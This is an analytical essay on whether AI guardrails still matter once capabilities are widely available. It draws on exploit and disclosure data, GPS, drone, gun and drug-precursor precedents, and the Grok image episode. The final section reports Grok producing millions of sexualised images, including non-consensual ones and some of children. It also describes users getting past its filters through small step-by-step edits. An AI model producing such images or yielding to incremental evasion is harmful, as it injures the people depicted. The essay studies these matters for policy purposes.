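The strongest argument for publishing flaws is that it makes developers fix them. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang tested this in 2005 with records from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates disclosure, and from the security website SecurityFocus. They reported that earlier disclosure led developers to release patches earlier, and that developers were faster still when CERT/CC had disclosed the flaw.

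This study measured repairs, not attacks, so it cannot show whether publication added harm, displaced it or brought it forward. It measures the benefit to weigh against any such harm. The seriousness of the flaws could again distort the results, since developers may hurry to fix the same dangerous flaws that others hurry to publish. CERT/CC may also choose to handle the more important flaws.

A faster patch is not much use if the software has countless other flaws. *The Oracle's Gambit* cites work by Eric Rescorla, who found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws makes software substantially better. It also describes a model by Canann in which disclosure improves welfare only if two conditions hold: flaws are so easy to find that attackers would attack anyway, and enough users still install patches. People who point to wide availability usually argue for the first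 condition and assume the second.

Some security companies pay researchers for flaws and tell selected defenders about them first. Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2008), in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, used two years of alerts to compare flaws disclosed through these markets with other flaws. The markets did not change the chance that attackers would ever exploit a flaw, but exploitation began later and the total number of alerts was lower.

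Compared with these markets, ordinary disclosure seems to have both brought attacks forward and added some. However, the buyers choose which flaws to buy and might prefer ones that are harder to exploit. If the result is sound, controlled access can reduce attacks even when information leaks or attackers eventually learn the secret.

### Published exploits and ready-made attack tools

An attacker who has only a description of a flaw must still work out how to exploit it, while one who has published exploit code may need only a target. Arora and colleagues included the availability of exploit code in their analysis and found no clear effect, but their study design left too little variation to measure one well.

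More recent counts suggest that most published exploits lead to no known attack. The security company VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for about 10,500 flaws catalogued in 2025, according to CIO Dive. VulnCheck (2026) reports that attackers had exploited about 1% of all the flaws catalogued that year by the end of the year. The catalogue gained roughly 48,000 flaws in 2025, so attackers had exploited about 480. Even if all 480 had a published exploit, around 95% of the flaws with published exploits had seen no known attack.

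Much of this material would not help anyone. VulnCheck found that many AI-written exploits did not work or were fake. In *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026), a VulnCheck researcher writes that his team had reviewed more than 17,800 exploits and write-ups by mid-August. ("PoC" stands for proof of concept, a demonstration that an exploit is possible.) The team rejected entries on the code-sharing site GitHub most often because they contained no exploit code.

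These counts do not show that publishing an exploit is harmless. They include no comparison with similar flaws that had no public exploit, and researchers often write exploits for flaws that attackers are already using. A few exploits that work against popular software could also account for most of the damage.

The best-known example is EternalBlue, an exploit for a Windows flaw that came from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017, and a month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. In May the WannaCry worm used it to spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. If they were right, even state hackers used a published exploit, though a state could presumably have built its own.

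Some of the harm from WannaCry probably would not have happened without the leak. Users were already installing the patch, so if attackers had needed a few more months to write an exploit, they would have found fewer unprotected computers. But people remember this leak because it went so badly, so it cannot show what usually happens.

Criminals also use tools published for legitimate work, such as Metasploit, a free collection of exploits that professional testers use to check clients' defences. Hughes and colleagues found that low-skilled criminals already relied on attack scripts written by others, which suggests that a new tool would probably replace some use of existing ones. A tool adds most when it can do something the existing scripts cannot, such as working through a whole network unaided.

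### More flaws in 2026, and a small share exploited

The disclosure studies above all use data from before 2008, when people found flaws and wrote exploits largely by hand. By 13 November 2026, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVE entries for the year, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs*. The website CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck believes researchers found most of the new flaws with AI's help, according to Loupia (2026) in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*.

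Attackers have exploited only about 1.4% of flaws, a share that Cornelißen describes as stable. On an optimistic reading, AI has made flaws much easier to find without making attacks much more common. Attackers can use only a limited number of flaws at once, so a new one mostly replaces an old one.

Data from the first half of 2026 support this reading. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in those six months, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of recorded flaws grew by 45%. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about the same as in 2024 (196) and 2025 (194). Garrity concluded that the effect of AI had been "real but modest".

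However, the share of flaws that attackers exploit is a poor measure of danger, because it can fall or stay level while attacks increase. It fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.9% in the first half of 2025 (VulnCheck, *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, 2026; Garrity). Part of the fall comes from record-keeping. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that VulnCheck and GitHub had been adding old flaws to the catalogue, which raises the total without giving attackers anything new. The article also reports that the number of flaws needing urgent attention had stayed flat, which supports the optimists.

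A stable share of flaws exploited would be worrying in the second half of the year. If 495 exploited flaws were 1.4% of the total, the catalogue gained about 35,000 flaws from January to June and therefore about 65,000 from July to mid-November. At 1.4%, attackers would have begun exploiting about 900 flaws in those four and a half months, or about 200 a month, compared with 82 a month in the first half. If they had continued at the earlier pace, the share would have fallen to about 0.6%. The optimistic reading therefore holds only if the share falls, so a report that the share is steady is evidence against that reading.

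Evidence of exploitation also arrives late, because attackers often begin using a flaw months or years after publication and defenders may take even longer to notice. Garrity accepts that it is too early to know whether the number of exploited flaws will catch up with the number recorded.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws whose discovery researchers had credited to AI, which is close to the rate for all flaws. This is reassuring about the flaws that defenders find and report, but it is very weak evidence about flaws that attackers find with AI, because attackers do not report them or credit the model.

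The first-half figures also cover a period before people could download GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, when the strongest hacking models had guardrails or were available only to selected users. Low exploitation in those months could mean that AI hacking is overrated or that the restrictions worked. Unless we can tell which, the figures can't support removing the restrictions.

### The shrinking time between a patch and an attack

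According to *The Oracle's Gambit*, coordinated disclosure protects users under three conditions:

- Attackers do not already know about the flaw.
- The developer can patch it before someone else finds it independently.
- Working backwards from the patch to an exploit takes long enough for users to update.

AI puts pressure on all three. Attackers and defenders using similar models may find the same flaw at about the same time, and according to the paper, working backwards from a patch now takes hours instead of days or weeks. Defenders can benefit too. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before Anthropic released the model publicly.

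Published figures on the speed of attacks vary widely. In 2014, the security company Recorded Future looked at 188 exploited flaws and found that attacks typically came 7.5 days after publication (Lemos, 2014, *Network Defenders Have About a Week to Patch Flaw, Study Finds*). An adviser at the same company said that the average time to exploit a flaw had fallen from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 hours in 2026 (Carrier Management, 2026). Garrity's median fell from 120 days to 80. Greenbone, which sells tools for finding flaws, cites a mean of minus seven days from the security company Mandiant.

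These figures can differ so much because they cover different flaws and use different averages. The mean can be negative when attackers exploit some flaws before publication. If attackers exploit four flaws five days after publication and a fifth 55 days before it, the mean is minus seven days, even though four of the five attacks came after publication. None of the figures is a good estimate of how long a typical flaw goes unexploited, because they exclude flaws with no known attacks, and most flaws have none.

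Garrity's falling median may also exaggerate the change. It covers every flaw that attackers were first seen exploiting during the period, however old the flaw was. When more new flaws are published, attackers have more of them to choose from, so the median age can fall even if they exploit no individual flaw any sooner. Garrity also found that the share of exploited flaws already under attack by their publication date fell from 28.9% to 23.4%, which does not fit the idea that attackers are getting faster at every stage.

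Even so, the evidence for the pessimistic reading is stronger on timing than on the number of flaws exploited. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Lee's Firefox test shows one way this can happen.

Meanwhile, organisations are getting slower at installing patches. In Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, the median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43, and 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a flaw (Tenable, 2026). If attackers have an exploit two days after a patch comes out and an organisation installs the patch on day 43, the organisation is exposed for 41 days, compared with 30 if it had installed the patch on day 32. A better model for finding flaws would not shorten this exposure unless it also helped the organisation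 install patches.

A count of exploited flaws leaves out most of this harm, because a flaw that attackers use against one company counts the same as one they use against 10,000. CIO Dive reports that attackers were exploiting flaws faster and on a larger scale, so the damage could rise even if the number of exploited flaws stayed flat.

The older studies also give a reason to expect more harm from early release in 2026 than when the researchers collected their data. Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many flaws at once, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overstretched security teams. Security teams now face more than twice as many new flaws as in 2025 and are taking longer to fix them.

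## Evidence from satellite navigation, drones, guns and drug chemicals

Governments and companies have also restricted physical technologies, and sometimes changed the rules after the technology was common. The US government stopped deliberately making civilian GPS less accurate in 2000, and the drone maker DJI stopped blocking flights near American airports in 2025. By contrast, governments added restrictions on untraceable guns and the ingredients of methamphetamine after both had spread. None of these cases closely matches an AI guardrail, but they offer some evidence of what happens when a restriction changes.

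### How the United States stopped degrading GPS

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of American satellites whose radio signals let a receiver calculate its position. It began as a military system, and the Defense Department added a varying error, called Selective Availability, to the civilian signal so that enemies could not use it to aim weapons. According to Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000), the calculated position could be wrong by 100 metres, and occasionally more. American forces had receivers that removed the error.

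The degradation of civilian GPS signals ended at midnight on 1 May 2000. *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability* predicted that accuracy would improve from within 100 metres to within 20. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* reports that at a station in Kentucky, 95% of a day's readings fell within a radius of 45.0 metres before the change and 6.3 metres after. The station could correct for disturbances in the upper atmosphere, so ordinary users got less accurate readings. *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001) put their expected accuracy at 10 to 20 metres or better.

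By then, many users had been getting around the error for years with differential GPS. A fixed station whose exact position is known measures the error in the satellite signal and broadcasts a correction. In simplified terms, if the signal puts the station 60 metres too far east, nearby receivers subtract 60 metres from their own readings. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) found that such systems routinely came close to one-metre accuracy in the United States and most other populated areas. Russia's GLONASS satellites also offered a signal with no deliberate error. The Coast Guard and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) were planning correction networks, so parts of the US government were paying to correct an error that the Defense Department was adding.

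The Defense Department and the Council disagreed about whether enemies would use these substitutes, as people now disagree about AI. The department thought enemies would probably use the plain civilian signal because it took less effort and skill, and that American forces could jam or destroy correction stations. The Council replied that anyone able to operate GPS-guided weapons could also set up a correction station, which was small, took less than an hour to install and was hard to detect. It added that 100-metre accuracy was enough for an attacker who only wanted to terrorise a city. On this view, the restriction did little to stop either kind of attacker.

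The Council recommended removing the error immediately but keeping, for three years, the power to restore it. It wanted the military to rely instead on jamming, which drowns out the civilian signal around a battlefield. Jamming also defeats differential GPS, since a correction is useless to a receiver that has lost the signal.

The government waited another five years. At the White House's *Press Briefing* (2000), Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defense, said the policy had been to keep degrading the signal until the United States could counter an adversary's use of GPS. The military finished the last convincing test shortly before its planners reported in February 2000. Money would not describe the method, but said it could block the signal in the Balkans, for example, without affecting Berlin or Athens. Selective Availability could only degrade the signal everywhere at once.

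Although people could get around the restriction, the government removed it only after building and testing a replacement that worked better against the same adversary and burdened everyone else much less. Aviation Today reported that the military was understood to have reserved the right to restore the error, which annoyed manufacturers, who had to keep designing equipment to cope with it. The removal became permanent only after September 2007, when the government decided to buy new satellites without the feature, according to *Selective Availability*.

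Some observers suspected other motives, such as discouraging Europe from building its own satellite system or helping American negotiators at a radio conference that month. Money denied that the conference was a motive, and the head of the government's ocean and weather agency said that foreign systems had not driven the decision.

The evidence that removal did no harm is thin. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, cited threat assessments, but these were forecasts that the impact on national security would be minimal. They were plausible when using an accurate position in an attack usually took a missile or an aircraft. Cheap drones that steer by satellite have since given many more groups that ability, though the drones can now also use Russian, European or Chinese satellites.

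### What happened when DJI removed its no-fly zones

DJI, a Chinese company, is the world's largest drone maker. In 2013 it introduced geofencing, software that uses a drone's position to keep it out of places such as airports and prisons, although no law required this. On 13 January 2025 DJI turned its American no-fly zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the app alerts the pilot but does not stop the flight (DJI, 2025). It had begun the same change in Europe a year earlier, and it extended the change to the rest of the world from November 2025.

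DJI argued that regulators hold the pilot responsible, and that geofencing burdened legitimate users. A pilot could get instant official permission to fly near an airport and still have to wait for DJI to review an application by hand. This delayed businesses and, more seriously, emergency services. DJI's map also differed from the FAA's in places. DJI did not argue that people could buy an unrestricted drone elsewhere, and it denied that American politics had influenced the change.

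Several controls remained. Most drones must broadcast an identity signal called Remote ID, which DJI compares to a licence plate. Pilots need permission to enter controlled airspace and face fines or prosecution if they fly there without it. The FAA has also suspended or revoked licences, in one case for a flight in restricted airspace near Mar-a-Lago, Donald Trump's Florida home.

These controls mostly work after a drone has taken off, whereas geofencing could keep it on the ground. ASSURE, a research alliance of universities, studied drone traffic near American airports and found that many flights were too short to give anyone much chance to intervene. Remote ID also has a limited range and is not required on hobbyists' drones under 250 grams, which DJI's geofencing had covered. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, said there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing had contributed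 significantly to aviation safety, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*.

The FAA publishes reports of drones seen near airports. The figures below for the first quarters of 2024 and 2025 come from The Debrief. The rest come from Magill (2026), *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter*.

| Period | Reported sightings near US airports |
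|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | 327 |
| January–March 2025 (DJI's change on 13 January) | 411 |
| April–June 2025 | 617 |
| July–September 2025 | 532 |
| October–December 2025 | 304 |
| January–March 2026 | 320 |
| April–June 2026 | 601 |

Sightings rise every summer, so the fair comparison is between the same months of different years. Reports for January to March rose 26% in the year of the change, then fell to slightly below the 2024 level. Pilots had to install the update before the restrictions disappeared, so any effect should have grown over the year. The figures are therefore weak evidence against a large and lasting increase.

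Drone sighting reports are weak evidence partly because many may be mistakes. In June 2026, the crew of an airliner approaching Newark reported a possible drone, but the FAA found no evidence of one. Three days later, a pilot reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet near New York's Kennedy airport, and inspectors found no damage. If 80% of 320 reports were mistaken, only 64 would involve a real drone, and doubling that number would raise the total by just 20%, to 384. Publicity could easily cause a change of that size. For instance, many people were watching the sky when DJI made its change because of a wave of reported drones over New Jersey in late 2024.

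Wildfire figures seem more alarming, but two fires account for most of the increase. *Record Drone Sightings Forced Wildfire Airspace Shutdowns Last Year* (2026) reports that the US Forest Service recorded 218 drones over active fires in 2025, compared with 125 in the previous seven years combined. Of the 218, 184 were at two huge fires near Los Angeles that began six days before DJI's change. The best-known accident, in which a drone tore a hole in the wing of a firefighting plane, happened on 9 January, when the no-fly zones were still in place. Without those two fires, the 2025 total is 34, almost double the earlier average of about 18 a year. That smaller increase could reflect DJI's change, but numbers this small also depend heavily on where the fires are.

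Geofencing had never worked perfectly. AOPA's *Study finds drones flying into danger* reports that researchers detected several drones within a nautical mile of the airport in Daytona Beach, Florida. DJI's software may have stopped two of them from flying, but the researchers could not tell how the others got past it.

A geofence can help even if people can get around it, because much of the danger comes from careless pilots. An attacker could buy another brand or build a drone, but a tourist who doesn't know an airport is nearby has no reason to do either. DJI says its earlier European change brought "no evidence of increased risk", but published no figures with that statement.

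Removing the geofence also moved some of the cost of safety to other people. Hunterbrook Media's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* warned that hundreds of sensitive sites might have to buy their own defences against drones. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Weighs Drone Restrictions Near Critical Infrastructure* that by June 2026 the FAA was proposing a process for restricting flights near certain fixed sites. Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) reported that in November the government announced a joint process for choosing and using equipment that can track or disable unauthorised drones. The government did not blame DJI for either step. But DJI removed its restriction before these measures were in place, whereas in the GPS case the military had its replacement working before it gave up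 the restriction.

### Untraceable guns spread years after the design files

In May 2013 a Texas group called Defense Distributed published files for the Liberator, a plastic pistol that people could make with a 3D printer. Within days, the State Department told the group to take the files down. By then people had downloaded them about 100,000 times, and copies stayed online.

Few home-made guns turned up in crimes for several years after they could reasonably have been described as available to everyone. Police asked the federal firearms bureau, ATF, to trace about 1,600 of them in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. Part of the rise came from police learning to recognise and report such guns, but the guns were also becoming much easier to make.

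Kits probably mattered more than printers. Companies sold nearly finished parts that a buyer could turn into a pistol with common tools. One popular kit took perhaps half an hour. The finished guns had no serial numbers, and many sellers did not check buyers' backgrounds. Patient hobbyists had long been able to make guns, but the kits made it easy enough for people who would not otherwise have made the effort.

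A federal rule that took effect in August 2022 treated such kits as firearms, so sellers needed a licence and had to add serial numbers and run background checks. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in March 2025, in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. The rule did not remove any design files from the internet, and people could still make guns for themselves where state law allowed.

National traces kept rising after the rule, but more slowly. They grew by about a third in 2022, to roughly 25,800, and by about 7% in 2023, to roughly 27,500. According to court documents, numbers had levelled off or fallen in several large cities, including New York, Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Baltimore. One would expect this if the rule worked on new buyers while police kept finding guns made from older kits.

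Some of the rule's apparent effect may have had other causes. Several states had passed their own laws, cities had sued a leading kit maker, and gun violence was falling across the country after the pandemic. Some buyers may also have switched from kits to printed guns, whose designs have improved since the Liberator. A full estimate of the rule's effect would subtract those printed guns from the number of guns it prevented.

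### Methamphetamine became scarce, then recovered

Methamphetamine is fairly simple to make, but its main ingredients, ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, require a complex, large-scale industrial process. As a result, few manufacturers produce them, and a government can put pressure on those manufacturers. In mid-1995, when methamphetamine use was rising, the US government disrupted the supply of these ingredients.

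Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured what happened next.

| Measure | Change after the disruption |
|---|---|
| Price | Tripled |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell 35% |
| Methamphetamine use among people arrested | Fell 55% |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% |
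| Property and violent crime | No evidence of a substantial fall |

The price was back to normal within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within eighteen. The hospital visits avoided in the meantime were a real benefit, which someone looking only at the end of that period would miss because users had found the drug again. If admissions fell by half at once and then climbed back steadily over eighteen months, the country avoided about four and a half months' worth of them. Some may only have been delayed, but an overdose avoided in 1995 would not necessarily happen later.

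Smaller restrictions had less effect. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited sales of cold medicines containing the same ingredients. Shops had to keep the medicines out of customers' reach, and most states required buyers to show identification. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) used the different starting dates to compare states before and after their laws, while allowing for changes that affected the whole country. This is a stronger design than following a single national event over time.

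The laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%, but the study found no change in consumption or drug arrests and no rise in the drug's purity-adjusted price. Users apparently replaced almost all of the lost supply with methamphetamine from outside their state, and imports from Mexico increased around the same time. The states still benefited from having fewer home laboratories, which produce toxic waste.

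Federal rules had already run into the same problem four times:

- A 1988 law covered the ingredients as bulk powder but not in processed forms such as tablets.
- A 1993 law restricted ephedrine tablets and other products sold without a prescription.
- A 1996 law tightened sales limits but exempted medicines in blister packs.
- A 2000 law lowered the limits and kept the exemption.

After each restriction on drug chemicals, producers switched to a source that the rules did not cover. They eventually turned to ordinary cold medicine, so the later restrictions affected people with colds.

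Dobkin and colleagues warn against using the 1995 result to predict the effect of ordinary enforcement, because the 1995 disruption was one of the largest and most sudden drops in drug supply in any rich country. A filter on one company's AI model is more like one state's limit on cold medicine when shops across the border have no limit. Filtering would resemble the 1995 disruption only if it affected most of the supply at once.

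Restrictions can also change who supplies a market. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* examined similar controls in the Czech Republic, where small producers had dominated the market. Organised crime and foreign groups became more involved, while overall arrests and non-fatal poisonings did not clearly change. If guardrails pushed amateur hackers towards professional criminal services, counting the users a chatbot refused would not measure this shift.

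### How often crime moves elsewhere

The methamphetamine laws could suggest that blocking one route sends people to another. Criminologists have tested this idea on many ordinary crimes. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means changing a place or product to make crime harder, typically with measures like better locks and street lighting.

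Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26% of the evaluations' 574 observations in which it could have shown up. In 27% they found the opposite, known as diffusion of benefits, in which crime also fell in places or categories that the project had not targeted. One possible reason is that offenders don't know exactly where a new measure ends, so they avoid the whole neighbourhood.

The 26% is the share of observations with signs of displacement, not the share of crime that moved. If new locks stop 100 burglaries on one street and 30 of them happen on the next street instead, that counts as displacement, but the locks have still prevented 70 burglaries. In the 13 studies where Guerette and Bowers could compare the two amounts, the displaced crime tended to be less than the crime prevented. The argument that a guardrail is pointless holds only if displacement is nearly total.

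A study that counts burglaries on neighbouring streets will miss displacement to more distant places or to other crimes, such as online fraud. Many of the 574 observations come from the same projects, and reviewers marked whether the results were "consistent with" displacement, which does not prove that it occurred. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* advises treating the figures as a general guide. But *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a separate review of 43 studies covering larger areas, also found that displacement was uncommon, so overly narrow study boundaries alone do not explain the result.

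These findings are a reason to measure displacement rather than assume it. They are a poor guide to what share of AI misuse would move to another system, because a person who knows about another chatbot can try it in a minute, while a burglar has to find another suitable house. The methamphetamine case also calls for caution, because users badly wanted one particular product, their suppliers earned money by finding it for them, and almost all of the users seem to have got it.

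### What separates the cases

| Case | Safeguard afterwards | What harm still required | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS degradation, lifted in 2000 | Regional denial, tested first | A weapon that could use the position | Officials expected minimal impact; the error never returned |
| DJI no-fly zones, lifted in 2025 | Warnings, Remote ID and penalties | A drone and a careless or hostile pilot | No clear lasting rise in airport sightings |
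| Gun kits, restricted in 2022 | Serial numbers and background checks | An older kit, or the skill and equipment to make a gun another way | Slower national growth; falls in some cities |
| Methamphetamine ingredients, disrupted in 1995 | Control over a few industrial suppliers | A new source of ingredients | Large fall in harm, mostly gone within 18 months |
| Cold medicine, restricted from 2004 | Purchase limits and identity checks | A supplier in another state or country | Fewer laboratories; no change in consumption |

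GPS is the strongest case for lifting a restriction, but lifting it depended on a replacement safeguard that also worked against people who had found a substitute. An AI company that replaces refusals with monitoring does not meet that condition, because it cannot monitor anyone who uses GLM-5.3 on a private server. Defences at the point of attack, such as repaired software and vigilant network defenders, are closer equivalents because they work whichever model an attacker uses. A company that cites GPS as a precedent for removing a guardrail on hacking should be able to point to such defences and show that someone has tested them.

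DJI's replacement was weaker, but it gave the authorities a way to identify many offenders. That is likely to deter a professional pilot who could lose a licence, but it does less to deter someone who never reads the warnings. Fining a pilot after a collision also cannot undo the collision.

Skill and materials explain much of the rest. A public file did not make guns easy for most people to produce, because they still needed a printer, other parts, ammunition and some patience. The kits removed most of that work. An AI model with no guardrails is more like the file if people need a rented server and some technical knowledge to run its weights, and more like the kit if it is a famous chatbot that answers anyone who types a question. Lifting that chatbot's guardrails would be like selling the first kits when the files were already public.

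How long the effect lasted depended on how quickly people could rebuild their supply. Methamphetamine makers needed up to eighteen months to recover from losing a major source of ingredients, while users facing only state limits on cold medicine could buy from elsewhere almost immediately. A guardrail on the best closed model is like the loss of a major source as long as no rival matches that model. Once an open-weight model matches it, the guardrail is more like the state limits for anyone able to switch.

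### Where software differs

Drug makers use up their ingredients and have to buy more, so a government that misses one shipment can try to stop the next. A downloaded model is not used up, so later restrictions cannot cause a shortage of GLM-5.3 like the methamphetamine shortage of 1995.

The developer of a hosted model can cut off a customer, much as a wholesaler can refuse an order, so evidence from drug chemicals is more useful for hosted models than for downloadable ones. GPS is a useful comparison for the same reason, because the Air Force controlled every satellite and changed the accuracy of receivers all over the world with one command. The military can also deny GPS within a region, but a developer has no similar way to cut off a model running on someone's own computer.

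Physical controls also matter less when the whole crime takes place on computers. Someone with a design file for a gun still has to make a working gun, and someone with a recipe for methamphetamine still has to get the ingredients. A hacking model can carry out a whole attack without its user making or obtaining anything physical. Once such a model is good enough, governments may have nothing to monitor the way they can monitor ephedrine factories.

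## Evidence from AI releases: sexual images and biology

Making a fake sexual photograph with AI takes no materials, and the user can post it a minute later, while a biological weapon still requires a laboratory and someone able to work in it. The harm from sexual images is also easier to count. Researchers have sampled AI-made sexual images by the hundred thousand, but no known biological attack has depended on AI, so the evidence on biology comes from experiments and the record of published research.

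### From face swaps to "nudify" sites

In December 2017, Reddit users made dozens of fake nude pictures of famous women with a face-swapping program, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026). Face-swapping tools then required considerable technical skill (*From Celebrities to Anyone*, 2026). In 2019, an app called DeepNude, which had more than 95,000 active users, made the process simpler. It worked only on women because its developers had trained it only on pictures of women.

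In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, and let anyone download the weights. The software came with a filter for sexual images, which users could switch off on their own computers. Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for the next major version, but people who wanted the old version kept it. Ding and colleagues report that people have since retrained Stable Diffusion and a similar model, Flux, into tens of thousands of variants for making intimate images of people without their consent.

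Most people who want such images don't need to handle model weights. A "nudify" site takes a photograph of a clothed person and returns a fake nude within minutes. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) counted 181 of these sites, which together had more than 40 million unique visitors a month, though someone who used several sites may have been counted more than once. Two of the 163 sites accessible in Britain checked that users were adults.

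Attempts to shut down nudify services have had limited success. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 sites in August 2024 and had sued the operators of 22 by February 2026 (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). Yet Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* found that visits to ten leading sites had risen 4% in six months, to more than 10 million in October 2025. Meta had run more than 25,000 advertisements for nudify tools that year. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* describes the services as adaptable when faced with regulation and moderation.

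By late 2025, people with no technical skill could and did use this capability, so it was widely available in the strongest sense. If wide availability makes guardrails pointless, one more tool without a guardrail should have made little difference.

### What happened when Grok joined in

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. It has a public account on X, so a user can reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to change it, and the result appears under the original post. In late December 2025, X added a feature for editing posted images with one click. On 31 December, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days and posted over 4.4 million in the next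 nine.

Several groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. Conger and her colleagues at the New York Times used AI models to sort a large sample and checked some of the results by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) used a smaller random sample. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers the days around the New Year. After X imposed restrictions, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou's *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examined whole conversations, including the users' requests.

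| Source | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | About 20,000 images, 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 of 4.6 million images, 29 December to 8 January | Photorealistic people in sexual poses, underwear, swimwear or similar | 65%, or about 3 million |
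| Fontana and colleagues | 50,041 conversations in which Grok made an image, 19 February to 27 March | Explicit requests for intimate images of a real person that Grok fulfilled | About 3% |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample was large enough that chance had little effect on its main figure. Chance matters more for the estimate that about 23,000 images showed children, which is based on 101 images in the sample. Allowing for chance alone, the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

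The estimates depend much more on which images are counted than on chance. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not look at users' requests, so its 3 million includes invented people, consenting adults, and photographs that were already revealing. Musk's bikini picture would count. The Center's total works out at 190 images a minute. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the detection company Copyleaks found roughly one non-consensual sexual image a minute in the stream it watched on 31 December. Neither figure is a count of victims, and the number of non-consensual images probably lies between the two.

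### What the restrictions achieved

X limited image-making on Grok's public account to paying subscribers on 8 or 9 January. On 14 January it announced that the account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing fell from around half at the New Year to below 10% on 13 and 14 January. Charging for the feature does not easily explain the drop. Unless subscribers have very different tastes from other users, charging would reduce the number of images but not the share that are sexual. Filters are a better explanation, and X may have been running them before it announced them.

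Together, the two measures could have cut images of people in minimal clothing on X by about 96%, even though anyone could avoid the guardrail by visiting a nudify site. Verified users made 22% of all images before the restriction and virtually all of them afterwards. If they carried on at the same rate while everyone else stopped, there would have been 22 images afterwards for every 100 before. About 50 of those 100 showed people in minimal clothing, compared with about two of the 22.

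Some of that reduction occurred because users moved to other xAI products. Conger and colleagues found that the restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. AI Forensics found that material made there was far more explicit than the pictures on X. Nobody has published how many users moved, so the 96% reduction is only an upper bound on the harm prevented.

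The filters also left gaps. Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Fontana and colleagues found confirmed cases throughout their five weeks of data. Users had built up many of them through small edits, such as opening a shirt, making a dress transparent or changing a pose, and a filter that checks one request at a time can allow every edit. Their 3% figure can't be used to measure how far abuse had fallen since January, because they used a much narrower definition than the earlier studies. It may also be slightly low, since they could no longer retrieve the images from 1,436 conversations, and X or the users may have deleted some of the worst.

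A few users caused much of the remaining abuse. The 1,526 confirmed cases came from 839 users, nine of whom accounted for a fifth of the cases. CIR's *Grok'd* found a similar pattern in data from 7 January and identified full or partial locations for 20 of the most persistent offenders. Closing a few accounts could therefore prevent a lot of abuse even where a filter fails, at least until the offenders open new ones.

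### What Grok added to tools that already existed

Before Grok, someone who wanted to humiliate a woman with a fake image had to find a tool, upload her photograph, generate the picture in private and post it. Fontana and colleagues point out that Grok turned these four steps into a single public request. The victim's photograph and the audience were already on X. In AI Forensics' sample, 95% of the posts that called on Grok were replies to someone else's post.

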